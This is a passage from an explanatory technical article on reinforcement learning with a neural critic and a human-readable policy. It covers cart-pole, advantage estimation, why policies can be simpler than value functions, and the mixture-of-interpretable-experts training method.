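# Reinforcement learning with a neural value function and a human-readable policy

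## What is a neural critic paired with a readable policy?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control something, such as a robot or a simulated vehicle, by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. Many of these systems have two learned parts. The policy, or actor, maps each situation to an action. The critic estimates how much reward will follow, and the training procedure uses these estimates to improve the policy. Usually both parts are neural networks, which have too many weights for anyone to follow by hand. A neural critic paired with a readable policy is a design that keeps the network for the critic but restricts the policy to a form a person can read, such as a short decision tree or a list of rules. The critic is used only during training, and the readable policy then runs without it.

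Engineers have several reasons to want a policy they can read. In *Policy Search in a Space of Simple Closed-form Formulas* (2012), Maes, Fonteneau and colleagues pointed out that turning a real problem into states, actions and rewards involves arbitrary choices. A policy can therefore be optimal for the formal problem but doubtful in practice, and someone who understands it has a chance of noticing. In a 2019 workshop paper, *Towards Reinforcement Learning of Human Readable Policies*, Akrour, Tateo and Peters gave another reason, which is that somebody may have to check that a policy is safe, ethical and fair before it is used in the real world.

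### The basic terms, on one small task

A standard exercise in the field is to balance a pole on a cart. Gymnasium's *Cart Pole* documents one common version, in which a hinge without a motor joins the pole to a cart on a frictionless track. The program pushes the cart left or right at every step, for at most 500 steps. OCaml's *Module Fehu_envs.Cartpole*, which documents another implementation, gives the remaining rules. The program receives four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. It earns a reward of 1 for each step the pole stays upright. The episode ends early if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre.

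Mathematically, this is a Markov decision process. *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts* (Akrour, Tateo and Peters, 2020) lists its six parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next under each action, a reward function, a discount factor γ, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Cart-pole meets this condition because the four numbers include the velocities.

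A policy π assigns to each state s a probability π(a|s) for each action a. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, with later rewards discounted:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With γ = 0.99, a full 500-step episode of cart-pole has a return of about 99.3, and an episode in which the pole falls after 20 steps has a return of about 18.2. Three further quantities build on the return:

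$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}[G \mid s_0 = s], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[G \mid s_0 = s, a_0 = a], \qquad A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

The value V is the expected return from a state when the program follows π throughout. Q is the expected return when the first action is a and the program follows π afterward. The advantage A measures how much better or worse an action is than the policy's average return in that state.

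Suppose the pole leans to the right, and the current policy pushes left or right with equal probability. A push to the right moves the cart back under the pole. For illustration, say the expected return is 60 after a push to the right and 10 after a push to the left. Then V is 35, the advantage of pushing right is +25, and the advantage of pushing left is −25.

### One step of training

*So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) sorts the algorithms that use these quantities to find a good policy into three families. Value-based methods learn Q and then, in each state, take the action with the highest Q. Policy-based methods adjust the policy directly. Actor-critic methods learn a value function and adjust the policy at the same time. Readable policies with neural critics belong to this third family.

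In an actor-critic training step, the program first runs the current policy and records every state, action and reward. In *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation*, Yang (2026) trained a cart-pole policy in 60 such steps, each with 1,024 moves of the cart.

The procedure then fits the critic to the records by ordinary regression. The network receives a state and outputs a number V(s), and training reduces the squared difference between V(s) and the return estimated from the records.

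Next come the advantages. Nobody can look up the true advantage of an action, as *Subjective functions* (2025) notes, so the procedure has to estimate it. The building block is the one-step error

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

which is positive when things turned out better than the critic's estimate. In the example above V(s) was 35. If a push to the right earns a reward of 1 and leads to a state worth 59.6, the error is 1 + 0.99 × 59.6 − 35, or about 25, the advantage of pushing right. Real estimates are noisier. Most implementations therefore combine the errors of many successive steps by a scheme called generalised advantage estimation, which Schulman and colleagues set out in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015):

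$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the estimate depends on the critic. At λ = 0, the estimate uses a single step and is biased by any errors in the critic. At λ = 1, it reduces to the observed return minus V(s), which doesn't have that bias but varies a lot between episodes. An algorithm can refit the critic before or after computing the advantages. Akrour and colleagues compute the advantages with the existing critic and refit it afterwards.

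Last, the procedure changes the policy. Write θ for the adjustable numbers in the policy and J(θ) for its expected return. The policy-gradient formula gives the direction in which to move θ:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) \approx \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \hat{A}_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

The term ∇ log π is the direction that makes the recorded action more probable. Multiplying it by the advantage gives an update that tends to raise the probability of actions that did better than average and lower the probability of those that did worse, in proportion to the difference. In practice, algorithms also keep each update small. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm that Yang used, removes the incentive to move an action's probability far from its old value. Other algorithms impose a KL constraint, a limit on the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old and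 new action probabilities.

The critic enters this formula only through its estimate Â, so it can take any form, though an inaccurate critic can bias the gradient. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, even write the rule with observed rewards in place of Â. The separation of policy and critic goes back to Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, who in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning With Function Approximation* gave the policy its own function approximator, independent of the value function, and showed that an approximate advantage function can help to estimate the gradient. The policy is more constrained than the critic because the formula needs the gradient of log π with respect to θ, and an ordinary decision tree, with its abrupt yes-or-no splits, does not supply a useful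 gradient for its thresholds. Much of the technical work on readable policies deals with this obstacle.

### The design

The pattern follows almost directly. Since the formula leaves the critic free, the critic can be as large as the task requires. The designer then fixes a policy class Π, the set of all policies that the chosen form and size allow, and training looks for

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi} J(\pi).$$

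Peters and Bagnell, in *Policy Gradient Methods*, define policy search as maximising the expected return within a fixed policy class. Methods with a readable policy also search within a fixed class, but they choose it so that a person can read every policy in it.

Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) note in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* that the actor and critic in many systems have similar architectures or even share weights. Their own system, SYMPOL, uses a decision tree as the actor and a full-size neural network as the critic, on the grounds that only the policy needs to be simple. In Yang's small, recent cart-pole experiment, the tree has seven internal nodes and eight leaves, with 51 adjustable numbers in total, while the critic has three layers of 64 units and roughly 8,700 adjustable numbers. In the run that Yang reports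 in detail, the tree reached a return of at least 475 out of 500 in every evaluation episode. The result is preliminary, as Yang says, because there were only two random seeds for each task, and cart-pole is an easy task. But it is typical for nearly all the parameters to belong to the critic, which a user can discard.

After training, the policy selects actions without the critic. A larger critic takes more computing time during training but doesn't add to what a person has to read.

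### The usual forms

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and finds 54 that learn a policy whose form makes it understandable. Not all of these have a neural critic, but the range of forms is much the same among those that do. The examples below are for cart-pole, with invented thresholds, except for the formula, which comes from Maes and colleagues.

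| Form | Specimen |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | Angle above 0? If yes: angular velocity above −0.5? If yes, push right; if no, push left. If the angle is not above 0, push left. |
| Rule list | If the angle is above 3°, push right; else if the angular velocity is above 1, push right; else push left. |
| Logic program | push_right ← leans_right(pole), room_on_right(cart) |
| Formula | Take the action u for which (x − 2)u is largest. |
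| Example states | If the state is close to "pole 5° to the right, cart at rest", push right. |
| Small linear controller | Push right if 3 × angle + angular velocity is above 0. |

A rule list is a tree in which one branch of every test leads straight to an action, so a person reads it from top to bottom and stops at the first rule that applies. In a logic program, the arrow means "if", so the action on the left follows when all the conditions on the right hold. These conditions can refer to objects and relations, whereas a tree would refer to raw numbers. The formula is an index that ranks the actions. It comes from a problem with one state variable x and two opposite actions, one positive and one negative. The positive action has the larger value when x is above 2, and the negative action does when x is below 2, so the whole policy is a threshold at 2.

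The policy of Akrour and colleagues compares the current state with a few stored example states, each with an action attached. Their trainable version blends these actions according to how close each example is to the current state.

### What counts as readable

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) criticized papers for calling models interpretable without defining the term, and separated several meanings, two of which fit readable policies well. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Here, a policy is readable when a person can follow by hand how a state leads to an action. This is simulatability, but in practice it also requires a good measure of decomposability, since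 a person learns little from following calculations on meaningless quantities.

A policy's form does not guarantee that people can understand it. Lipton concluded that linear models, rule systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, because a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list can be harder to grasp than a compact neural network. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) likewise notes that each rule may be simple, but people cannot work out the result in their heads when there are very many rules.

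How quickly a decision tree becomes unreadable as it grows depends on what the reader wants to know. A tree of depth 10 can have 1,024 leaves, but any single decision takes only ten comparisons. A reader can follow those ten to see why the cart went left at one moment, but has to consider the whole tree to find out whether the policy ever pushes the wrong way. Lipton accordingly suggested that simulatability may come in two versions, one based on the total size of the model and one based on the work needed to produce a single output. Total size seems more relevant for safety checks.

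Nearly every readable form comes with a size limit, because a policy that is too large is hard to follow even if each part is readable. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sets a maximum depth for its tree models for this reason. Maes and colleagues made the limit part of the problem statement. They defined a policy's complexity as the number of symbols in its shortest description and searched only policies with at most K symbols, where K was 5 or 6. Akrour and colleagues fixed the number of example states in advance. Earlier work with a related method had used more than 3,000 example states for a double pendulum with four state variables, which is too many for a person to follow. Akrour and colleagues' own method learned a walking policy for a simulated four-legged robot with 28 state variables using ten example states.

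Decomposability also requires the inputs to be understandable. The four cart-pole measurements meet this condition because they have plain meanings. A tree that tests the 37th output of an image-processing network is not readable, even if it is short, and a linear controller is no longer clear if it works on complicated transformations of the state instead of the state itself.

Yang's tree is a borderline case. At each node a smooth gate sends the state partly left and partly right, so the action probabilities depend on all eight leaves. The training penalty Yang proposed makes each node depend mainly on one or two measurements (on cart-pole the effective number fell from 2.94 to 1.62), which helps decomposability. But a person would still have to compute seven gates and mix eight leaves to get the exact output. By Lipton's stricter test, Yang's tree is therefore less readable than a tree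 of the same size with yes-or-no splits.

Lipton's remaining kind of transparency applies to the learning algorithm, and means being able to predict whether training will converge and to what. Training with a neural critic lacks this transparency. A reader can see what the finished policy does in each state but cannot see as clearly how training produced it.

### How the pattern differs from its neighbours

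Several other approaches also end with a tree or a formula on the page.

Another approach is to explain a neural policy after training. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) fits decision trees and linear formulas to agents that had already learned Atari games. The formula for one Ms. Pac-Man agent has a constant and eight weighted terms. The neural network still selects the actions, and the formula describes the network but may be wrong in places. A readable policy avoids this mismatch because people inspect the same tree that selects the actions.

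Distillation, in which a readable policy learns to copy a trained neural policy, comes closer to this pattern. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) uses a trained actor network to generate a large collection of states and the actions it takes in them, trains a tree to reproduce these pairs, and then prunes the tree to make it shorter. The tree can replace the network in use, but it learns from the network's actions rather than from a critic's advantages, which estimate how well the tree's own actions worked. Akrour and colleagues prefer to train the readable policy directly against a critic, partly because a simple policy may need a different strategy from a complex one, such as crawling where a network would run, and it can't find that strategy by copying.

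The value function can also be made readable. Saulières describes methods whose trees hold Q-values in the leaves, and the program picks the action with the highest value. Silva and colleagues derive both a value version and a policy version of the same kind of tree. A leaf of a value tree might read "push left 10, push right 60", and a leaf of a policy tree "push left 1%, push right 99%". The value tree also shows how good the situation is, but it must approximate the returns themselves and not just which action is better.

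### Origins

Researchers searched for short policies before pairing them with neural critics. In 2012 Maes and colleagues generated every formula up to a given length from a small set of operators, variables and constants, grouped the formulas that led to the same choices on a sample of states, and kept the shortest in each group. On one benchmark this reduced 106,856 formulas to 907 distinct policies. They then treated each policy as a slot machine with an unknown payout and divided a budget of simulated episodes among them, giving more trials to those that looked promising. They used no critic, and each trial yielded one return for a whole episode.

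This worked well on small problems. The policy (x − 2)u scored 64.04, compared with 36.03 for random actions and 64.3 for the best published result from fitted Q iteration, a value-based method. Maes and colleagues warn that the comparison with fitted Q iteration is loose, because that method had to learn from a fixed sample of data. But the number of formulas grows quickly with their length, and the hardest configuration, a bicycle-balancing task with formulas of up to six symbols, took about 17 days.

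In a 2019 workshop paper, Akrour and colleagues proposed a training scheme that combines a complex function approximator for value predictions with a policy constrained to a simple, readable structure. They tested it on a simulated hopping robot and a two-legged walker, using between 5 and 40 example states. The journal version extended the tests to seven tasks with 25 runs each and revised how the algorithm picks its example states.

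The literature has no settled name for this pattern. Saulières groups readable policies by form, and so lists the 2019 paper under fuzzy rules, alongside methods that train without a critic. Tree policies have a separate category.

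## Why simplify the policy and not the value function?

An actor-critic system learns two functions, and a designer could make either of them readable. Akrour and colleagues chose the policy because it "usually has a simpler functional shape" than the value function, which makes it easier to approximate. The full argument has three premises. First, policies are often simpler than value functions. Second, a simple function loses less accuracy than a complicated one when it is approximated in a small form. Third, people who inspect a controller mainly need to know what it does, which depends only on the policy. Most of the research concerns the first premise, which holds in many tasks but not all.

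### A corridor

A program moves through a corridor of five cells with an exit at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and each step has a penalty that depends on the cell where it starts. A step left from cell 1 hits the wall, so the program stays in cell 1. There is no discounting. Since a detour only adds penalties, the best policy is to go right in every cell.

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
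|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a step | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| V, and also Q for a step right | −14 | −11 | −10 | −6 | −5 |
| Q for a step left | −17 | −15 | −15 | −11 | −11 |
| Best action | right | right | right | right | right |

As a decision tree, this policy is a single leaf with no tests. A tree that gives V exactly needs five leaves, because V is different in each of the five cells. With a hundred cells, the tree for V would need a hundred leaves, and the policy would still need one.

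The policy can be this much simpler because the choice of action ignores most of what Q contains. Adding any function f of the state to Q leaves the best action unchanged:

$$\arg\max_a Q(s,a) = \arg\max_a \big[Q(s,a) + f(s)\big].$$

Setting f to −V turns Q into the advantage. Q is therefore V plus the advantage, and only the advantage affects which action is chosen. In the corridor, V differs by 9 between the two ends, while the margin by which "right" beats "left" stays between 3 and 6. Dayan and Singh observed something similar in mazes with a penalty for each move, where the advantages might typically be −1, 0 or 1 while the values range up to the greatest distance from the goal. They expected advantages to be easier for a neural network to represent, and possibly easier to learn. A policy requires even less information than the advantages, because it depends only on their order.

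### Anderson's experiment

Anderson tested the idea on a chain of 13 states in *Approximating a Policy Can be Easier Than Approximating a Value Function* (2000). The program starts in state 1 and has to reach state 13. Action A moves it forward in states 1 to 4, and action B moves it forward from state 5 on. The wrong action moves it back. Each move has a penalty of 1, except that entering states 8, 9 and 10 has penalties of 7, 6 and 5 respectively.

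Anderson gave two learning algorithms the same neural network with one hidden unit. That unit can switch its output at one place along the chain. This is enough for the policy, which changes from A to B between states 4 and 5, but Anderson argued informally that Q needs at least one more unit to follow the steep changes in value further along.

Q-learning, a value-based method, came close to the best possible total of about −28 after 33,000 trials, but then got worse. By trial 43,150 the network fitted the steep stretch around states 8 to 10 much better, but this had moved the point where the two actions' values cross. As a result, the preferred actions in states 5 and 6 were wrong, and the program could no longer get past state 5. Further training moved the network back and forth between these two configurations. A method that adjusted the policy directly, without a value function, settled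 near −28.

Anderson's general explanation is that a value function has to represent both the boundaries between regions with different best actions and the variation in value inside each region, while a policy needs only the boundaries. But he warned against drawing general conclusions from the experiment, and the warning seems right. Q-learning solved the task when the network had a second hidden unit, so the gap in complexity was small. The gap mattered because the network was so tightly limited, and any function that has to fit on a page is similarly limited.

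Anderson also noted that value estimates can speed up learning. This suggests keeping a value function for training but giving it a larger network, as the pattern does.

### Why one action stays best over a region

The other early source for the premise, *Classifier-Based Policy Representation* (Rexakis and Lagoudakis, 2008), treats the policy as a classifier, a function that sorts states into classes, one for each action. Rexakis and Lagoudakis derived optimal policies for two standard tasks, balancing an inverted pendulum and driving a car up a mountain, then examined the policies' structure and measured how well various classifiers could represent them. In both tasks, the best action stays the same over large connected areas of the state space.

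Rachelson and Lagoudakis (2010), in *On the Locality of Action Domination in Sequential Decision Making*, report that good policies for most problems have a lot of structure of this kind. A short calculation shows why it is common in smooth tasks. Suppose the best action's Q exceeds the second-best's by Δ in some state, and neither Q changes by more than L per unit of distance. The gap can then shrink by at most 2L per unit, so the same action stays best within a distance of Δ/(2L). In the cart-pole example, Q was 60 for a push to the right and 10 for a push to the left, a gap of 50. If each Q changes by at most 5 per degree of tilt, and the other measurements are held fixed, pushing right stays best for at least 5 degrees either way, while V could change by as much as 25 over those 5 degrees.

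A policy with large regions can still be long if the boundary between them doesn't suit the chosen form. The cart-pole controller "push right if 3 × angle + angular velocity is above 0" divides the states into two regions separated by a slanted line. A tree that tests one measurement at a time can only approximate that line with a staircase, and each step adds leaves.

### A combination lock

The simplicity premise fails for some tasks. Consider a lock with the code 7-2-9-5. The state is the number of digits still to enter, a wrong digit resets the lock, and opening it earns a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the optimal values are:

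| Digits left | V, and also Q for the correct digit | Q for any other digit | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.656 | 7 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.656 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.656 | 9 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.656 | 5 |

For the lock, V is clearly simpler than the policy. With k digits left, V is 0.9 to the power k − 1, whatever the code or the length of the lock. The policy has to contain the code, which can't be shortened if its digits are random.

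Unlike V, Q gives the correct digit a higher value than the other nine in every state, so anyone who has Q can read the code off it. Someone who has only V knows that having three digits left is better than having four, but not which key to press. To work that out, they would also need a model of the lock, which describes the state that follows each action. The code therefore has to be in the policy, in Q or in the model.

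A critic that estimates only V can still help to train the policy, because the training records show what each digit did and so supply the information about the code. With three digits left, the critic's values give a one-step error of 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0 for the correct digit and 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81, or about −0.15, for a wrong one.

So the comparison depends on which value function is meant. Many systems with readable policies use a critic that estimates V, and for those the premise tends to hold, but has exceptions.

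### The formal results

Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, studied how complex the optimal policy, the optimal value function and the model (including the rewards) are to represent. They measured complexity in two ways. The first comes from computational complexity theory, and treats a function as easy if a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute it with a fixed depth and a size that grows only polynomially with the problem. The second is whether a neural network with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width can represent the function.

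| Class of problem | Model | Optimal policy | Optimal value function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT MDPs and NP MDPs | easy | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| CVP MDPs and P MDPs | easy | easy | P-complete |

The policy is easier than the value function in the lower row. CVP stands for the circuit value problem, which is to compute the output of a given logic circuit. In these tasks, the state contains a circuit and the node values computed so far. Each action names a node, and the environment fills in its value if that node's inputs are ready. The reward is 1 if the output node's value is 1. To act well, a policy only has to pick a node whose inputs are ready, which it can check locally. Computing the value function requires knowing the circuit's output. That problem is P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time, and most theorists believe that parallel computation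 cannot speed such problems up much. P MDPs extend the construction to any P-complete problem.

In 3-SAT MDPs, the optimal policy and the optimal value function are both hard to compute. The state contains a logical formula, and the first move is a choice between giving up for a reward of 0.5 and setting the variables one by one. Setting them earns 1 if the assignment makes the formula true and 0 if it doesn't. The right first move therefore depends on whether any assignment works, and deciding that is NP-complete, so no efficient method is known. NP MDPs generalise this to any NP-complete problem.

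The two constructions suggest expecting a simple policy when the same action is right whatever the outcome, as in the circuit tasks. In the formula tasks, the program has to predict the outcome before it can choose an action, so the policy is as hard to represent as the prediction.

The results for neural networks follow the same pattern, under the standard assumption that fixed-depth networks cannot solve P-complete or NP-complete problems. Feng and Zhong also prove a more general result about Q. If the states are strings of bits and the number of actions is not too large, the optimal Q is at least as complex as the optimal policy, apart from a small circuit that compares the actions' values. This is because comparing those values is enough to obtain the policy from Q. The lock is consistent with this result, which is about Q, because in the lock it is V that is simpler than the policy.

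These theorems give limited support to readable policies. A circuit of polynomial size can have millions of gates, so a policy that is "easy" in their sense can still be unreadable. They also rely on a comparison circuit, which a decision tree doesn't have. If Q is 0 for a push to the left and 3 × angle + angular velocity for a push to the right, two short formulas describe Q completely, but no finite tree that tests one measurement at a time reproduces the resulting policy exactly. A policy written as a tree can therefore be longer than the formulas for Q.

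Feng and Zhong add an experiment on four simulated control tasks, one with a pendulum and three with walking or running bodies. They trained an agent on each task, used it to generate between 30,000 and 300,000 data points, and fitted neural networks of several sizes to the transitions, the rewards, the policy and Q. In every configuration, the relative error was largest for Q, smaller for the policy, and smallest for the transitions and rewards. This is better evidence about ordinary tasks than the constructed problems are. But the trained agent may not have been optimal, and the experiment fitted only neural networks, so it does not show how large a tree would need to be to represent the policy.

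### The critic evaluates the restricted policy

The theorems and the two worked examples concern optimal policies and their values. In the pattern, the critic instead estimates the value of the current readable policy, however good or bad that policy is.

A simple policy can have a complicated value function when its environment is complicated. In the corridor, the policy "always go right" is very short, but its value differs in every cell because the values depend on the costs along the way. This is a good reason to leave the critic unrestricted even when the policy is tiny.

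The theorem about Q does not apply here, because it assumes that choosing the highest-valued action reproduces the policy. Suppose the designer allows only two leaves for the lock's policy. A reasonable policy enters 7 or 2 with equal probability while more than two digits are left, and 9 or 5 with equal probability after that. It eventually opens the lock. The Q of this policy ranks the correct digit first in all four states, since moving forward is always better than starting again. A policy that followed this ranking would enter the whole code without a mistake, but it would need four leaves. So an accurate critic can indicate improvements that no policy in the allowed class can make, and some return is lost as a result.

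### Making the value function readable instead

Simplifying the value function instead of the policy can make the program fail even on a simple task. Suppose a corridor has 100 cells with the exit at the right end, and every step gives a reward of −1. Q is described by two small trees, one for each action, with two leaves each, and each leaf holds the average value of its cells. If the tree for "right" splits after cell 50, its leaves hold −75.5 and −25.5. If the tree for "left" splits after cell 40, its leaves hold about −82.5 and −32.5. In cells 41 to 50, the program compares −75.5 for going right with −32.5 for going left, and goes left. It then steps back and forth between cells 40 and 41 and never gets out. Each tree summarizes its own action's values fairly, but the correct choice depends on a difference of 2 between the actions, and averaging introduces much larger errors. A policy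 tree needs only one leaf, which always chooses "right".

Linear model U-trees avoid this failure. They also use one tree per action, but each leaf holds a linear formula instead of a constant, and in this corridor the value is very nearly a straight line. Liu and colleagues introduced these trees to copy the Q-values of a trained neural network. The procedure collects moves and the network's Q-values, fits a formula in each leaf, and splits a leaf in two where the error stays too large. Liu and colleagues found that the trees matched the network's values well, but the network still played better.

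Green and Sheppard, in *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning*, tested these trees on cart-pole and two other small control tasks. Pruning a finished tree improved its match with the network's Q-values or left it about the same, but had a mixed or negligible effect on its play. They had expected both to improve. The result makes sense if much of the error in Q does not affect the choice of action. The trees also usually played better when the network they copied was more robust to noise, perhaps because copying introduces errors that act like noise.

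There is also more to read. On cart-pole, each leaf formula has four weights and a constant. To find out what the program will do in one state, a person has to follow two trees to their leaves, work out two formulas and compare the results.

In the master's thesis *Genetic Programming For Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, which Akrour, Tateo and Peters reviewed, Janjus (2023) looked for readable formulas for Q instead of trees. An evolutionary search proposes the shape of the formula, and gradient steps like those in deep Q-learning tune its constants. The method beat two other genetic-programming methods in the most complex environment tested. This result is encouraging for readable value functions, but such a comparison in a student thesis is not enough to show that they are a better choice than readable policies.

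A designer could also use trees for both the actor and the critic. If they share one tree, its leaves have to separate states by value as well as by action, so the one-leaf policy for the five-cell corridor grows to five leaves. With two separate trees, the policy stays short, but a small critic tree may be inaccurate and misdirect training. Making the critic readable also adds little, because nobody needs to read it to know what the program will do. There are few clear examples of using trees for both. The bachelor's thesis *SPLIT-PO* (Hellouin de Menibus, 2025) describes both actor and critic as trees at one point but later describes the critic as a separate value network, so its results are not good evidence for a tree critic.

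### What people need to inspect

Someone who checks a controller for safety wants to know which states lead to which actions, and they can read this directly from the policy. With readable Q-values, they would have to compare the actions' values in each state, and with V alone they would also need a model. Akrour and colleagues give the example of published solutions to the Rubik's cube, where a person finds the current position in a list and makes the move next to it. They can use the list, or check it for mistakes, without knowing how much each position is worth.

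This premise is weaker when the reader wants to know why the program acts as it does. "Always go right" doesn't show that a wrong step in cell 5 reduces the expected return twice as much as one in cell 1. The value function contains that information, but a reader can't see it in an opaque critic. For an engineer who has to approve the behaviour, the policy is probably still the better part to make readable, because it determines what the program does, while the values only estimate the return.

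## How can a policy be built from a few stored example states?

Akrour and colleagues designed a policy with the same form as a published solution to the Rubik's cube. It stores a small number, K, of states encountered during training and attaches one action to each. A person can read it as a series of rules: if the current state is close to stored state 1, take action 1; if it is close to stored state 2, take action 2; and so on. They call each state-action pair an expert and the whole policy a mixture of interpretable experts.

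The method is for tasks in which an action is a list of numbers, such as the torques of a robot's motors, rather than a choice between options such as left and right. The designer fixes K in advance, and the critic stays a neural network. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the stored states, because they must be states that actually occurred, so training cannot improve them by small adjustments.

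### The policy

A strict version of these rules would find the nearest stored state and carry out its action. Choosing the states would then be a purely discrete problem, and a good policy is hard to learn that way. Akrour and colleagues' policy therefore blends the stored actions and gives more influence to experts whose states are closer. If expert i has the stored state sᵢ, the action aᵢ and an adjustable weight cᵢ, its influence in state s is

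$$w_i(s) = c_i \exp\!\big(-\tau \lVert s - s_i\rVert^2\big).$$

Here ‖s − sᵢ‖ is the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance, and τ, the temperature, sets how quickly the influence fades with distance. The mean action is

$$\mu(s) = \frac{\sum_i w_i(s)\,a_i}{1 + \sum_i w_i(s)}.$$

During training, the program draws its action from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution around this mean so that it tries nearby actions. To study a finished policy, Akrour and colleagues always used the mean itself as the action.

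The 1 in the denominator stands for a default action of zero, which has the same influence in every state. For a robot whose actions are torques, an action of zero means leaving the motors off.

For example, suppose a task has one state variable and one action variable. Expert 1 has the stored state 0 and the action +1, expert 2 has the stored state 2 and the action −1, both weights are 4, and τ is 1. At state 0.5, expert 1's influence is 4 × e^(−0.25) ≈ 3.12, and expert 2's is 4 × e^(−2.25) ≈ 0.42. The mean action is (3.12 − 0.42) / (3.12 + 0.42 + 1), or about 0.59. The table gives the same calculation for other states.

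| State | Share of expert 1 | Share of expert 2 | Share of default | Mean action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.20 | −0.77 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

At state 5, the default action has almost the entire share. Without it, the policy would divide two tiny influences by their sum and apply action −1 at full strength, even though 5 is far from both stored states. Akrour and colleagues added the default partly because dividing by such small numbers made the policy too sensitive to small changes in the state. A large default share is also a sign to the reader that the state is far from the stored states.

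"Unfamiliar" here means only that a state is far from all K stored states. The program may have visited a region many times in training without storing a state there. A mean action of zero is not enough to identify an unfamiliar state, because the mean is also zero at state 1, where the two experts cancel each other out.

Blending also makes the policy a little harder to read than its rules make it look. The stored action at state 0 is +1, but the policy applies 0.77 there because a fifth of the blend comes from the default. Raising both weights to 40 would bring this to 0.94. For a robot with 28 state variables and ten experts, working out one action by hand means computing ten distances over 28 numbers each and then averaging ten actions. In practice, a reader looks at the few experts with large shares and ignores the rest.

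*SMoSE*, by Vincze, Ferrarotti and colleagues, is a later mixture of experts for continuous control that avoids the averaging. Its readable router picks a single small sub-policy at each step.

### The training loop

*Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts* (Akrour, Tateo and Peters, 2020), an earlier version of the journal paper, lists the training settings. Each round collects 3,008 steps, estimates the advantages by generalised advantage estimation with λ = 0.95, and then refits the critic. The procedure trains two copies of the critic, each with two hidden layers of 64 units, and uses the lower prediction to compute the targets. Training lasts 1,000 rounds, or about three million steps, on the four hardest tasks and 500 rounds on the others.

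The policy begins with one working expert, whose stored state is the first state the program encounters. This expert has a weight of 1 and an action of zero, so the program's actions are at first only random noise. After the first batch of data, the procedure fills the other K − 1 places with the recorded state-action pairs that have the highest advantages. These new experts start with a weight of zero, so they do not affect the policy's behaviour until a later update raises their weights.

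From then on, two kinds of round alternate. In one, gradient ascent adjusts the actions, weights and noise while the stored states stay fixed. In the other, a random search tries to replace some of the stored states.

### Adjusting the actions and weights

Write q for the policy that collected the data and π for the new one. The gradient rounds look for the π that maximises

$$L(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim q}\!\left[\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{q(a\mid s)}\,A_q(s,a)\right]$$

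under two constraints:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, q)\big] \le \epsilon, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\big[\mathcal{H}(\pi)\big] \ge \beta.$$

The objective grows when the new policy makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. In the experiments, the KL limit ε was 0.015.

The second constraint sets a minimum for the entropy H, which measures how widely the program's actions vary in a given state. This constraint matters more here than for a neural policy. A policy with one working expert can't improve much at first, and if its actions stopped varying early, the program would stop exploring before it had found useful states to store. Akrour and colleagues applied no minimum until the entropy had fallen to half its initial value, then lowered the minimum at a steady rate.

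When a proposed update exceeds the KL limit, as it often does, the procedure moves only part of the way from the old parameters to the new ones. In the small example, suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and a gradient step would change the weights from 4 and 4 to 8 and 2. At state 0.5, the mean action would rise from 0.59 to 0.81. The KL divergence between two Gaussians with the same standard deviation is half the square of the difference between their means, measured in standard deviations. Here it is 0.093, about six times the limit.

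The largest permitted fraction of the step has no simple exact formula, so Akrour and colleagues derived two upper bounds on the divergence that are easy to solve. Their procedure uses whichever bound allows the larger step. In the example, that step goes about 25% of the way, giving weights of 4.98 and 3.51 and a divergence of 0.011. The real calculation averages over all recorded states. After setting the weights, the procedure shortens the change in the actions and the noise in a similar way. The shortening is differentiable, so gradients can pass through it, and every policy that gradient ascent tries satisfies both constraints.

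### Choosing the stored states

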